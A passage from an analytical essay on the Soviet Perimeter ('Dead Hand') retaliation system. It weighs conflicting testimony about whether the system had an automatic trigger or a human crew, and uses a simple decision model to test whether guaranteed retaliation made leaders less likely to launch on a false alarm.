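In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman, a former Moscow correspondent of the *Washington Post*, describes three duty officers in an underground bunker who would launch the command rockets once they had the advance permission, had lost contact with the leadership and had signs of nuclear explosions. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but decided to keep people involved.

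In an interview published by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman traces the system to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to deploy the Pershing II and Soviet leaders came to fear a strike that would kill them. The decree on the command rocket is several years older. Both dates can be right if the rocket began as a backup radio channel, as missilery.info suggests, and planners later added arrangements for retaliating if the leadership was dead. In that case, the rocket may have existed before planners decided how it would be triggered, which would help explain why officials remember different designs.

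Blair's position is less clear. In his 1993 article, he wrote that the order to the command rocket came from a radio station, but did not say whether a person or a circuit there would send it in a war. Hines cited this article twice in three pages, once beside the statement that the automatic system was operational by the late 1970s and once beside the conclusion that it was unclear whether anyone had ever fully deployed it. Ten years later, in the *Washington Post*, Blair wrote of "semi-automatic" retaliation. Burr and Savranskaya list the later article, with a 2002 book by the military historian Steven Zaloga, as support for the view that the system went into service with an automatic trigger. But the word "semi-automatic" does not establish this, because it also describes a system in which sensors determine when a crew receives launch authority and the crew then decides whether to use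 it.

Podvig holds that Perimeter always needed people to act and that the Soviets only considered a fully automatic version. He knows the Russian material well, but he is weighing other people's testimony rather than giving his own.

These accounts are also less independent than they look. Hoffman and Thompson both relied on Yarynich. Blair knew him too, and the research centre Blair headed published Yarynich's book on nuclear command in 2003. Yarynich had worked on the system and had no obvious reason to invent a crew, but much of the detailed public evidence for that crew goes back to him.

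### A crew but no automatic trigger?

Most writers now reconcile the testimony by saying that the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets and the bunker crew, and designed an automatic trigger but never put it into service. Hines came close to this view in 1995, though his account did not include the crew. He concluded that the command rockets were very probably deployed, and that the institute had taken the trigger as far as a design and possibly a prototype.

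Much of the evidence fits this explanation, especially Surikov's story and Danilevich's final statement. It also makes sense of the names, since engineers and officials could easily have used "Dead Hand" for the rejected design while outsiders used it for the system that replaced or survived it. Akhromeyev told Hines in February 1991 that the General Staff's work in the 1970s was meant to secure absolute control over nuclear weapons and prevent their unauthorised use, and a commander with those priorities would probably have disliked Surikov's circuit.

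Kataev may have been describing Surikov's design without knowing that the General Staff had vetoed it. The sensors he described are nearly the same as Surikov's, and he may have known that the design had been approved by the party secretary for military industry, whose field was also that of Kataev's department. The date makes this explanation harder to accept. According to Hines, Kataev held his post only until 1985, so he would have had to learn of the design early or hear about it later, perhaps from Surikov at INOBIS. The explanation also requires that Kataev was simply wrong to say the trigger was operational. He cannot have been loosely describing the crew, because he had just distinguished an ordered launch from an automatic one.

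Korobushin's account is the hardest to reconcile with a crewed system. He said that nobody had to push a button and that the system would work even if every nuclear command centre were destroyed, apparently including the crew's bunker. He might have called a crewed system automatic because it needed no order from Moscow, and a crew with strict instructions to launch on certain signs would have little discretion. But if Surikov told the truth about him, Korobushin knew the automatic design well enough to advise against it, so he can't have confused the two.

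Korobushin may have been boasting. He was a retired general, he was angry, and he had feared an American first strike for a decade, so he had a reason to tell an American that such a strike would have failed. He may also have advised Akhromeyev to reject Surikov's trigger because the rocket forces already had one, which would be a bigger problem for the usual explanation. This would be possible if the rejection came as late as 1988. The main evidence against it is Danilevich's statement that the idea was never developed in practice. But Danilevich was a strategist speaking from memory, the tape is imperfect, and he had described the system differently a few minutes earlier.

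The first possibility still seems more likely, because it requires only that one man exaggerated. For the second to be true, Danilevich, Yarynich and Podvig would all have to be wrong about whether the General Staff accepted an automatic trigger. Akhromeyev could have explained what he rejected and why, but he killed himself in August 1991, after giving Hines two interviews and more than a year before Korobushin mentioned the Dead Hand.

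## The designers' reasons: certain retaliation and less haste

Korobushin presented the Dead Hand as proof that the Americans would gain nothing by killing the Soviet leadership. Valery Yarynich, the retired colonel who described the bunker crew, agreed that the purpose was to make retaliation certain, but he also said that Perimeter made Soviet leaders less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Far fewer witnesses support this second claim.

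### Yarynich's career

Yarynich was a communications specialist. As a young officer he served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles, which cleared forest north of Kirov for its base. In *On the brink of the abyss in the Urals*, Yarynich (2012) recalls the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when he was 25 and on the staff of the rocket corps in that region. His superiors sent him to a division near Nizhny Tagil to make sure it would receive its orders from Moscow and, if necessary, launch its missiles on time.

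When he arrived, fuel tankers were already on their way to the launch sites. Once a crew had fuelled a missile of that type, he explains, it could only launch the missile or drain and discard it. He wondered whether the expense of discarding missiles might influence the decision to launch at a critical moment. Then the telegraph at the command post printed "Brontosaurus", the signal to switch to wartime radio frequencies. Moscow was never supposed to send that signal in peacetime. The duty officer's hands trembled as he took the tape.

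Yarynich believed afterwards that the world had escaped "only by a miracle". Fifty years later, he thought primitive technology might have helped. The missiles took many hours to prepare, which gave Kennedy and Khrushchev time to reach an agreement. By 2012 hundreds of missiles on both sides could launch within a minute or two of an order, and he wanted governments to end that readiness.

Hoffman described Yarynich's later career in a tribute that West Hawaii Today printed after his death in December 2012. In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals and found that a radio signal could get out of a command post the rocket forces were building inside a mountain. The next year he got the job of perfecting Perimeter, which Hoffman calls a "troubled system" at the time, and it went on duty in 1985. Yarynich then moved to a research group in the General Staff,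 where his computer models convinced him that the command system was both the most important and the most vulnerable part of a nuclear force.

In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously passed details of Perimeter to Blair. Blair's organisation, the Center for Defense Information, published Yarynich's book *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* in 2003. According to Hoffman, Yarynich spoke out because he feared that missiles on constant alert would one day lead to an accidental or mistaken launch. Yarynich also thought the United States and Russia could deter each other with far fewer warheads if they told each other how their command systems worked, but neither government took up the idea.

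### What the designers claimed

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports both reasons as Yarynich gave them in conversation. The first was that the Soviet Union would be certain to strike back, however much of its leadership and communications an attack had destroyed. The second was that the system would relieve the people in charge. "We remove unique [presumably sole] responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said. He also said that the system existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

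Alexander Zheleznyakov, whom Thompson identifies only as a former Soviet space official, put the second reason more bluntly. He said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that, whatever happened, "there still would be revenge".

Thompson concludes from the two men's accounts that the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves. His example is the Pershing II missile, which he says Soviet planners expected to hit 10 to 15 minutes after radar detected it. If the radar picked up something ambiguous, the leaders could arm Perimeter and wait. If it turned out to be a flock of geese, the system would stand down. If it was an attack, the explosions would confirm it, and explosions on one's own territory are much easier to confirm than a launch thousands of kilometres away.

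Thompson and Hoffman both describe a leader who is unsure whether a warning is real. Thompson's leader needs a way to find out before it is too late to respond, while Hoffman's needs a way to avoid making the decision and so hands it to somebody else.

### Time, the cost of waiting and responsibility

The relief these men describe could mean more time to decide, less to lose by waiting, or less personal responsibility. A system could provide one of these without the others.

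Arming Perimeter does not change how long a missile takes to arrive, so Thompson's own phrase, "Perimeter bought the Soviets time," is not literally true. Leaders get more time when missiles are slower, sensors detect them earlier or launch orders travel faster. Yarynich valued this kind of time in his memoir of 1962, but in the passages Thompson quotes he does not claim that Perimeter provided it.

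If leaders arm Perimeter and then die while waiting for confirmation, the crew can still launch the surviving missiles, so the leaders risk less by waiting. Zheleznyakov makes this argument when he says that revenge would come regardless. Yarynich's remark about avoiding a mistake fits the same argument, though he does not state it explicitly.

The assurance of retaliation would work best on someone who wants to launch early because he expects no later chance to give the order. It would do less for someone afraid of losing the weapons themselves. Yarynich's friend Viktor Yesin, later a colonel general, was a lieutenant with the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He told Yarynich that he and his colleagues had decided to fire if American aircraft attacked their positions. Knowing that an attack on Moscow would be answered might have calmed them a little, but it would not have protected their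 missiles from bombing.

Hoffman's version is about responsibility, and Yarynich's phrase "unique responsibility" suggests the same concern. With Perimeter, a leader does not have to order the deaths of millions of people on the basis of a radar picture. He still has to arm the system and is responsible for doing so. But a launch also requires nuclear explosions, a loss of contact with the General Staff and an act by the crew, so he no longer starts the retaliation alone.

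The final decision then falls to whoever is in the bunker. Thompson suggests that this might be a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old fresh from a military academy. He suggested to Yarynich that any soldier in that position would launch, since he would be cut off, holding a checklist, and surrounded by evidence that the enemy had destroyed his country. Yarynich insisted that the crew "can" launch, stressing the word. When Thompson asked what he himself would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

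That answer weakens his first reason. If the man who got Perimeter working did not know whether he would have launched, the system made retaliation after a decapitation strike possible, and perhaps likely, but not certain. Yarynich seems to have accepted this. He told Thompson that before 1985 Soviet engineers had designed several systems that could retaliate with no human involvement, and that the high command had rejected them all. Commanders who wanted certain retaliation above everything else would have had reason to accept one.

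Blair describes a crew with less room for judgement. In his 1993 article, the apparatus itself forms the launch order after it detects the explosions and the broken link, and a small team is there only "to carry out certain mechanical procedures". If that is accurate, nobody would really decide to retaliate once the leader had armed the system, so his responsibility would not pass to the crew in any meaningful sense.

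A leader who bears less responsibility may also be less cautious. Arming Perimeter is a smaller step than ordering a launch, so a frightened leader might take it on weaker evidence. This is an improvement if he would otherwise have ordered an attack, but if he would have done nothing, it adds the risk that the sensors or the crew will make a mistake. Blair thought no one could know how likely an accidental launch was, but he was sure that the danger rose in a crisis, which is when the leaders were supposed to arm the system.

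### Leaders who needed relief

In the best-known story about a Soviet leader facing this decision, Brezhnev was frightened when his staff asked him to push a button at the 1972 exercise. Burr and Savranskaya report that he had just heard that an American attack would destroy 85 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The story depends on the memory of one general who was there and told it about twenty years later. But it fits the study's broader finding that the leaders knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that none of them believed the official line that the country could survive one.

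Kosygin was averse to launch on warning, and he also strongly opposed pre-emption, which means striking first when an enemy seems to be preparing a nuclear attack.

Neither man seems to have been the kind of hothead Zheleznyakov described. A military planner had more reason to worry that such leaders would never give the order than that they would give it too early, especially after Brezhnev's stroke in 1976. The interviewees described the leadership of those years as largely incompetent and indecisive. Brezhnev's successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, were also seriously ill in office, and Chernenko died about two months after Perimeter went on duty.

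So relieving the leader of responsibility could have been meant to make retaliation more likely, rather than to encourage restraint. If the General Secretary was too frightened or too ill to order a launch in ten minutes, the country could still strike back under a system that needed only his permission in advance. Hoffman's hesitant leader, who hands over the decision because he cannot make it, fits this motive just as well.

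Some military leaders fit the description of hotheads better. Burr and Savranskaya write that in the 1960s Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other military leaders looked for ways to pre-empt an American attack, because they believed that a surprise strike would leave the Soviet Union almost unable to retaliate. Zheleznyakov's argument directly counters that belief, since commanders who are sure they can retaliate have less reason to strike first. But he named nobody, and he may have meant anyone who might panic in a crisis.

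### Was restraint really a motive?

Yarynich joined the work on Perimeter in 1984, ten years after the government ordered the command rocket. He is therefore a good witness to what the people finishing the system thought it was for, but a weaker one on why the leadership originally wanted it. Zheleznyakov is harder to assess because Thompson does not say whether he worked on Perimeter or how he knew its purpose. Neither man, as Thompson quotes him, describes a meeting where anyone made the argument for restraint to Brezhnev or his successors. The argument could have calmed a leader in a crisis only if someone had explained it to him beforehand and he believed it.

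Yarynich also had a reason to remember Perimeter as a way to prevent hasty launches. By the time he met Thompson, he had campaigned for years against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, and he was proud of the system he had helped to build. If Perimeter allowed leaders to wait, his life's work was consistent with his later convictions. This does not make him unreliable, since someone intent only on defending the system would hardly have admitted that he might not push the button.

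Blair's 1993 article gives only one purpose for the system, which is to stop a sudden strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. It does not mention calming Soviet leaders, even though Yarynich was one of Blair's informants. Yarynich may not have described it to him that way. Blair may also have left it out because he was writing a short opinion piece in favour of taking weapons off alert, and a doomsday machine that reduced the risk of war would have complicated his case.

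Danilevich made nearly the opposite argument. He thought better warning and faster launches reduced the need for an automatic system, whereas in Thompson's account Perimeter reduced the need for a fast launch. Danilevich was talking about the idea of a fully automatic system, so he does not directly contradict Yarynich, but he evidently did not see speed as the main problem.

The best independent support for the restraint motive comes from the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya summarise, which date from well before Thompson spoke to Yarynich. After Grechko and his colleagues had looked for ways to pre-empt, the political leaders came to understand the danger of nuclear war better. Later in the 1960s they insisted that the armed forces and the defence industry make retaliation possible. The measures listed in the summary include harder silos, better warning and better command systems, such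 as command missiles. On this account, the command rocket was part of a move away from striking first.

This supports only part of the claim. The leaders wanted to be able to retaliate so that they would not have to pre-empt, but that does not mean they wanted to wait for explosions before deciding. According to the same summary, defence leaders were putting more emphasis on launch on warning, and pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The evidence also consists of recollections from after the events. Thompson cites no Soviet document from the 1970s or 1980s that names restraint as a purpose of Perimeter, but since Hines had no access to the relevant archives, this absence proves little. An instruction telling the General Staff to arm the system on a doubtful warning instead of preparing to launch would be strong evidence of that purpose.

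The design weakly supports the claim. In the sequence Yarynich describes, an armed system shuts itself down if the General Staff is still in contact and no further explosions follow. A leader who had armed the system because of a doubtful radar signal would want this feature, but so would officers who cared only about keeping control of their missiles.

### Other reasons to build it

There is much better evidence from the time that the Soviets feared an American attack. In September 1982 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the General Staff, told the Warsaw Pact's chiefs of staff that the situation was very dangerous. Thompson quotes him comparing it with 1941, when many people in the Soviet Union had not believed war was coming. The following spring President Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield in space. Soviet officials thought the shield could never stop their whole arsenal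 but might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. That gave them another reason to make sure every surviving missile would launch. But Reagan's plan, like the Pershing II, came too late to explain the decree of 1974.

Both of Yarynich's reasons follow from the fear of a surprise attack, so that fear does not show which reason mattered more. Someone who expects a surprise attack wants to be sure of retaliating and is also more likely to mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

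The missile industry had its own interests. Burr and Savranskaya say that under Brezhnev, industrial chiefs increasingly made the decisions about strategic weapons, and supplied the armed forces with more missiles than they had asked for and some types they did not want. When Dmitry Ustinov, who came from the defence industry, became defence minister, General Makhmut Gareev felt that the enemy had taken over the armed forces. Yuzhnoye was part of this industry, and the command rocket gave it another use for a missile it had already designed.

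But Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully convinced that the industrialists had so much power over the size of the missile force. Their influence also explains why the rocket was built better than it explains why the system kept a human crew. If Surikov's story is true, the industry's representatives approved an automatic trigger and the General Staff rejected it.

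Imitation may also have played a part. The United States already had command rockets, and Soviet planners who knew about them could have wanted their own even if they didn't think the rockets would encourage restraint.

The main reason for the original order for the command rocket was probably the fear that launch orders would not get through, since that motive appears in both the technical histories and Blair's article. By the mid-1980s, at least one person working on Perimeter seems to have believed it would also let leaders wait. Whether anyone persuaded the leaders of this is unknown.

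## Does guaranteed retaliation make waiting easier?

Yarynich's claim that Perimeter helped prevent a mistaken launch depends on how a leader would weigh two errors. He could launch on a false alarm and start a nuclear war himself, or he could wait during a real attack and die before ordering retaliation. If he knows that retaliation will come even if he dies, he has less to lose by waiting.

A small decision model with invented numbers can illustrate how much difference this makes. Nothing suggests that Soviet planners used one like it.

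### The threshold for launching

Let p be the probability the leader assigns, after a warning, to the attack being real. C is the loss from launching on a false warning, including the damage from the American reply. R is the extra loss from being struck without replying, beyond the damage the attack does whatever he decides. The chance that his forces will reply if he waits is r.

If he launches at once, he loses C when the warning is false, so his expected loss is (1 − p)C. If he waits, he loses R only when the attack is real and no reply follows, so his expected loss is p(1 − r)R. Launching is the better choice when p is greater than

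p* = C / (C + (1 − r)R)

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.1C | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| R = C | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| R = 10C | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

When R equals C, increasing r from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 0.53 to 0.91. A leader who would have launched on slightly better than even odds now has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the warning is true. When R is ten times C, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.50, so he would still launch on a warning he thought only slightly more likely to be true than false.

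The odds he requires are C divided by (1 − r)R. Raising r from zero to 0.5 doubles them, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by ten. The argument for restraint is therefore much stronger if retaliation is almost certain than if it is likely.

It also matters mainly in a crisis. Suppose the sensors produce a convincing false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never miss a real attack. On a quiet day, when the leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 per cent, and he waits in every case in the table. In a crisis, if he puts the chance at 1 in 400, the same alarm raises it to about 71 per cent. With R equal to C, he then launches if r is 0.1 or 0.5 and waits if it is 0.9.

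### What Perimeter could do for r

Retaliation requires missiles that survive, an order that reaches them, and a person or machine to send it. Perimeter helped with the order but did not protect the missiles. Surikov, the engineer who said he had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet leaders doubted whether their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, if at all. He meant the missiles and launch equipment as well as the communications.

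American analysts overlooked the opposite problem. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), a book about the American system, Blair argued that they had concentrated on how many weapons would survive and neglected the vulnerable network needed to control them.

The retaliation also has to be large enough to matter, though the Soviet requirement may have been modest. Podvig cites a Soviet document suggesting that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and these to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader satisfied with that could have a high r despite enormous losses.

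The bunker crew lowers r because the officers might not launch. Suppose the equipment has a 95 per cent chance of working after an attack, but the officers have only an even chance of launching. That is one way to read Yarynich's admission that he did not know what he would do. Then r is about 0.48, and with R equal to C the threshold is 0.66. If a circuit replaces the officers, r and the threshold are both 0.95. A leader facing the 71 per cent warning would therefore launch if retaliation depended on the officers, but wait if it depended on the circuit.

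So the argument for restraint, taken by itself, favours the fully automatic design. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that an automatic mode was discussed in the 1980s but did not get enough support from the leadership, and that the command system never operated that way. Those who rejected it either valued near-certain retaliation less than the model assumes or worried more about errors by the machine.

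The leader's choice depends on the r he believes in, which may differ from the true r. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. The participants also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the humans after a mistake. A General Secretary who had never seen Perimeter work might have given it little weight, however reliable it was.

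### If striking early limits the damage

An early launch might also destroy American weapons that had not yet left their bases, a benefit the model has so far left out. If D is the value of the damage that destroying them would prevent, a leader who waits during a real attack loses D whether or not his forces reply later. The threshold becomes C / (C + (1 − r)R + D).

Perimeter does not reduce D. If R and D both equal C, raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the threshold only from 0.34 to 0.48, and guaranteed retaliation (r = 1) would raise it only to 0.50.

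Surikov thought this consideration was important. He told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, mainly because leaders doubted they could retaliate. He also said that a retaliatory-meeting strike was a much less attractive fallback, because it would let the United States launch its arsenal first. Perimeter could have reduced the doubts about retaliation, but leaders would still have had a reason to destroy American missiles before launch.

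The second motive applies more strongly to pre-emption than to launch on warning. By the time a satellite reports an attack, the attacking missiles have left their silos. A Soviet launch at that point could hit only what the Americans had held back, such as reserve missiles, bombers still on the ground and submarines in port. D is therefore smaller for a leader who has received a warning than for one who is considering striking first.

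In a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig disputes Surikov's description of Soviet policy. He writes that the Soviet Union dropped the idea of a first strike soon after it began to study its options systematically. It never had a realistic ability to carry one out, and it was less interested than the United States in limiting damage by destroying enemy weapons.

Podvig draws on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov used "retaliatory-meeting strike" more narrowly than many writers do, to mean launch from under attack, and Hines understood Surikov's use of the term in the same way. Khromov called a launch before any warheads landed a "meeting strike" and, according to Podvig, maintained that the Soviet Union had never relied on it.

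Surikov described what he thought leaders believed, while Khromov described the rules for giving the order, so both may be partly right. Soviet leaders could have followed rules that required them to wait and still privately doubted that waiting would work.

Fast-launch policies elsewhere also had more than one motive. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that American planners marked Soviet missile bases, airfields and command centres for rapid destruction, and regards the risks of launch on warning as a logical consequence of those plans. A guarantee of later retaliation will not satisfy officers who want to hit such targets quickly.

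### If revenge has no value

A positive R is hard to justify once deterrence has failed, because destroying American cities would not bring back anyone in Moscow. If a leader sees no value in retaliating, R is zero and p* is one, so he will wait on any warning short of certainty, whether or not Perimeter exists.

The table shows much the same for a leader who gives revenge little weight. With R at a tenth of C, he already requires a probability of 0.92 when r is only 0.1. Perimeter changes the decision most for leaders who care strongly about striking back, like the hotheads in Zheleznyakov's remark.

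R can include more than revenge. A leader might want to stop the attacker from dictating terms to the survivors, or he might feel bound to carry out the policy he had announced. His generals might also value retaliation more than he did. But R would be ten times C only if failing to retaliate were ten times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it is hard to see why a leader who cared about his own population would think so.

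More than one person also had to agree. In reply to a reader's question below his 2019 post, Podvig wrote that the designers made sure the General Secretary did not have sole authority and that the preliminary command could not be bypassed. If every participant in the conference call must consent, one cautious participant could prevent a hasty launch even if he had never heard of Perimeter.

### Wrong launches by the system itself

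An armed system might launch when the supposed enemy had not attacked, or when the leaders were still alive and did not want to retaliate. Let q be the chance of this each time the leaders arm the system. Arming it reduces the total risk of a mistaken launch only if it lowers the chance of a hasty launch by more than q.

Suppose the chance of a hasty launch in a severe crisis is 3 per cent without Perimeter and 1 per cent with it. Arming the system is then worthwhile only if q is below about 2 per cent. But leaders might arm it more often than they would consider a launch. If they arm it in five crises for each one that would otherwise carry the 3 per cent risk, q has to be below about 0.4 per cent.

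The main danger was a single explosion that also cut the links to the General Staff, since a false radar signal could not set off Perimeter by itself. Such an explosion might come from an accident, a limited strike or a third country's missile.

Requiring an explosion, a dead link and a crew's decision to launch lowers q, but by less than it would if the three were independent. If they were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But an explosion near Moscow could cut the links, and a crew who saw both signs would have strong reason to believe that the war had begun. If the chance of an explosion is still 1 in 100, but the links fail after half of such explosions and the crew then launches nine times out of ten, the chance of all three is about 1 in 220.

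The crew is therefore a weaker check than it appears, because its evidence comes from the same apparatus. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to give up one's own judgement to a machine. In Iraq in 2003, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect signals from automated radars, although a person made the final decision to fire. Officers cut off in a bunker would probably have had even less information to check their instruments against.

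Perimeter would most help a leader wait in the same crises in which Blair expected the risk of an accidental launch to grow. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare that benefit with the risk.

### Taking more risks before the warning

A leader who feels protected against decapitation may also be less careful to avoid a crisis. He might hold out longer in a dispute or put his forces on alert sooner, which would give the other side more reason to consider attacking.

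In the earlier example, the chance of attack during the crisis was 1 in 400, so an alarm meant a 71 per cent probability that an attack was real. With R equal to C, an r of 0.9 was enough to make the leader wait. If he behaves more boldly because he trusts the system, and the chance of attack rises to 1 in 40, the same alarm means a probability of about 96 per cent. He launches, even though r is still 0.9. If the alarm is false, Perimeter has failed to prevent a mistaken launch. The mistake also comes in a crisis where a real attack was ten times more likely than before.

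There is little evidence about whether Perimeter made Soviet leaders bolder. None of the witnesses describes this happening, but there was also little opportunity for it, because Mikhail Gorbachev soon succeeded Chernenko and relations with the United States then improved. Horowitz and colleagues do suggest that some states might automate nuclear launches to gain leverage over an opponent. Such a state would build the system in order to take greater risks.

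### Was there a hasty launch to prevent?

In *The logic of accidental nuclear war* (1993), Blair describes both superpowers as having vulnerable command systems, a policy of launch on warning and warning sensors of doubtful reliability. These conditions fall in the dangerous part of the table, where r is low, so leaders are willing to act on weak evidence.

Leaders might have had little chance to weigh that evidence. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), Blair calls much of the decision process "quasi-automatic" and compares it to "going to war by checklist". If he is right, the human decision was already largely scripted, so relying on Perimeter would not have meant giving up a careful one.

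In Podvig's account, Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before ordering a launch, which leaves much less risk of a hasty launch for Perimeter to prevent. Khromov's notes support him, describing riding out the attack as the main option, partly because it gave more time to decide. Podvig adds that this procedure took a good deal of pressure off the decision makers.

This is useful support for the restraint argument from someone other than Yarynich, though the remark about pressure is Podvig's, not Khromov's. It also changes the argument, because if the rules already forbade launching on warning, Perimeter had few hasty launches to prevent. It could instead make the rules easier to accept, since leaders who agreed to wait for explosions knew that their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

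In Blair's (2014) less reassuring account, the Soviet Union built deep bunkers and a "dead hand" but also copied the American policy of launch on warning. If so, the leadership kept the option of a faster launch even though it had a more certain way to retaliate. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia still had thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch. That readiness doesn't prove a policy of launch on warning, because launch from under attack also requires it.

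Khromov wrote in his notes that combining the options of riding out an attack and launching under it would make an aggressor less confident of the result. Planners with that aim would not give up fast launches just because slower ones had become more reliable.

Russian doctrine has since moved towards launch on warning, at least on paper. The 2020 version allows Russia to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant mainly to make an attacker uncertain. But if Perimeter is still on duty, as General Karakaev said in 2011, Russia evidently does not see it as a reason to rule out launching on warning.

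### Other ways to survive a first strike

A state can also raise r by protecting its weapons and command posts, without giving a machine or an isolated crew any part in the decision. Blair mentions deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas for sending orders to submerged submarines. A missile submarine at sea is hard to find, so it can survive long after the silos are destroyed. In port it is an easy target, and Surikov thought the submarines most likely to take part in a Soviet first strike were those tied up at the pier. He added that submarine missiles had become accurate enough for such a strike by the late 1980s. The same weapons can therefore raise r for their owner and give the other side more reason to fear an attack.

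Silo-based missiles with several warheads can also make waiting easier. In a passage quoted by romeosquared.eu (2021), Podvig argues that if their owner really plans to ride out an attack, such missiles "actually improve crisis stability" and protect against errors in warning and command. Each surviving missile carries several warheads, so a few are enough for a reply. Arms control specialists usually consider these missiles dangerous, because each one is a tempting target and its owner may want to use it before losing it.

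Protecting the missiles was expensive. Khromov said that the 1980s programme to make them able to launch amid nuclear explosions, especially the work on electronics, cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s. Converting an existing missile to carry a radio was probably far cheaper, but it could only supplement these measures.

Estimates of r also varied widely, even for the United States, the richer superpower. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s was that the American command system would ensure massive retaliation after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps not a well-coordinated one. Yet the declassified American studies that Blair described in 2014 all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and destroy its means of sending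 launch orders.

Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation, while states with secure forces see little to gain from it. The model gives the same result. If r is already 0.9, a machine that raises it to 0.95 reduces the loss to a leader who waits during a real attack by only 0.05R, compared with 0.8R if it raises r from 0.1 to 0.9. The danger of a wrong launch may be the same in both cases.

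In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, calls launch on warning the riskiest option and urges the Russian and American presidents to give it up together. He argues that neither country would lose any deterrent effect, because both have forces that can survive a first strike. He admits that nobody could verify the promise at first. He makes his case without mentioning Perimeter.

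Towards the end of his life, Yarynich went further and co-wrote a study of forces that cannot launch quickly. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011) simulated attacks on American and Russian forces many times with randomly varied outcomes. It assumed that single-warhead missiles in silos would need hours to prepare for launch, and that mobile missiles, submarines and other forces would need days or weeks. As long as missile defences were limited, enough of the silo missiles survived to maintain deterrence.

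Under such an arrangement a leader could not launch on a false warning even if he wanted to, so the threshold would no longer matter. The main objection is that slower forces, though they reduce the danger from a false alarm, might tempt an enemy who thought he could get his own missiles ready first. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes this tension between the risks of deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use, in which measures against one can make the other worse. The forces that survived an attack would also still need an order to launch, and the command rocket was originally meant to deliver one.

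## Why a deterrent was kept secret

Perimeter's guarantee of retaliation could make Soviet leaders more patient even if nobody in Washington knew about it. But if the system was also meant to discourage the Americans from trying to kill those leaders, American planners had to know it existed, and Moscow did not tell them.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. A rogue American general sends his bombers to attack before the Soviets have announced the machine, and Strangelove, the US president's scientific adviser, points out that a secret doomsday machine deters nobody. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), a commentary on Thompson's article, takes its title from his complaint.

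In Dr. Strangelove, the Soviets planned to announce their doomsday machine within days. Perimeter had been on duty for nearly nine years when Blair described it in 1993, and for almost 27 when General Karakaev confirmed that it existed. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was created, told Thompson that he had never been informed of it, so he could not even have hinted at it in negotiations.

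### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why a negotiator might want to give up some of his own freedom. He imagined a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with somebody else that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

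If the seller has not heard of the bet, he may keep asking for $19,000, and the buyer can no longer give way. The sale then falls through, though both men would have gained from it. Schelling calls such a bet a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see it and understand it.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. Some threats only announce what a person would do anyway. Others involve an act that would also hurt the person making the threat, who would have no reason to carry it out once the threat had failed. An enemy who understands this may not believe him. One solution is to give up the choice in advance. "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment," Schelling wrote. For example, a man who visibly carries explosives that any assailant would set off may be safer than one who keeps control of them.

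*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that his own interest lies in avoiding certain actions. A commitment can therefore deter him only if he knows about it.

A hidden commitment can also make a disaster more likely. In the 1956 essay, two people bargaining by letter may each sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can back down. Presidential Directive 59 created a similar danger, because under it a president might have ordered a few strikes on Soviet command posts in the hope of ending a war before it became total. If Perimeter had been armed, those strikes could have caused both the explosions and the loss of communications it was built to detect, and the crew could have launched every surviving missile in response. An American who knew about the system would have had a good reason not to strike the command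 posts.

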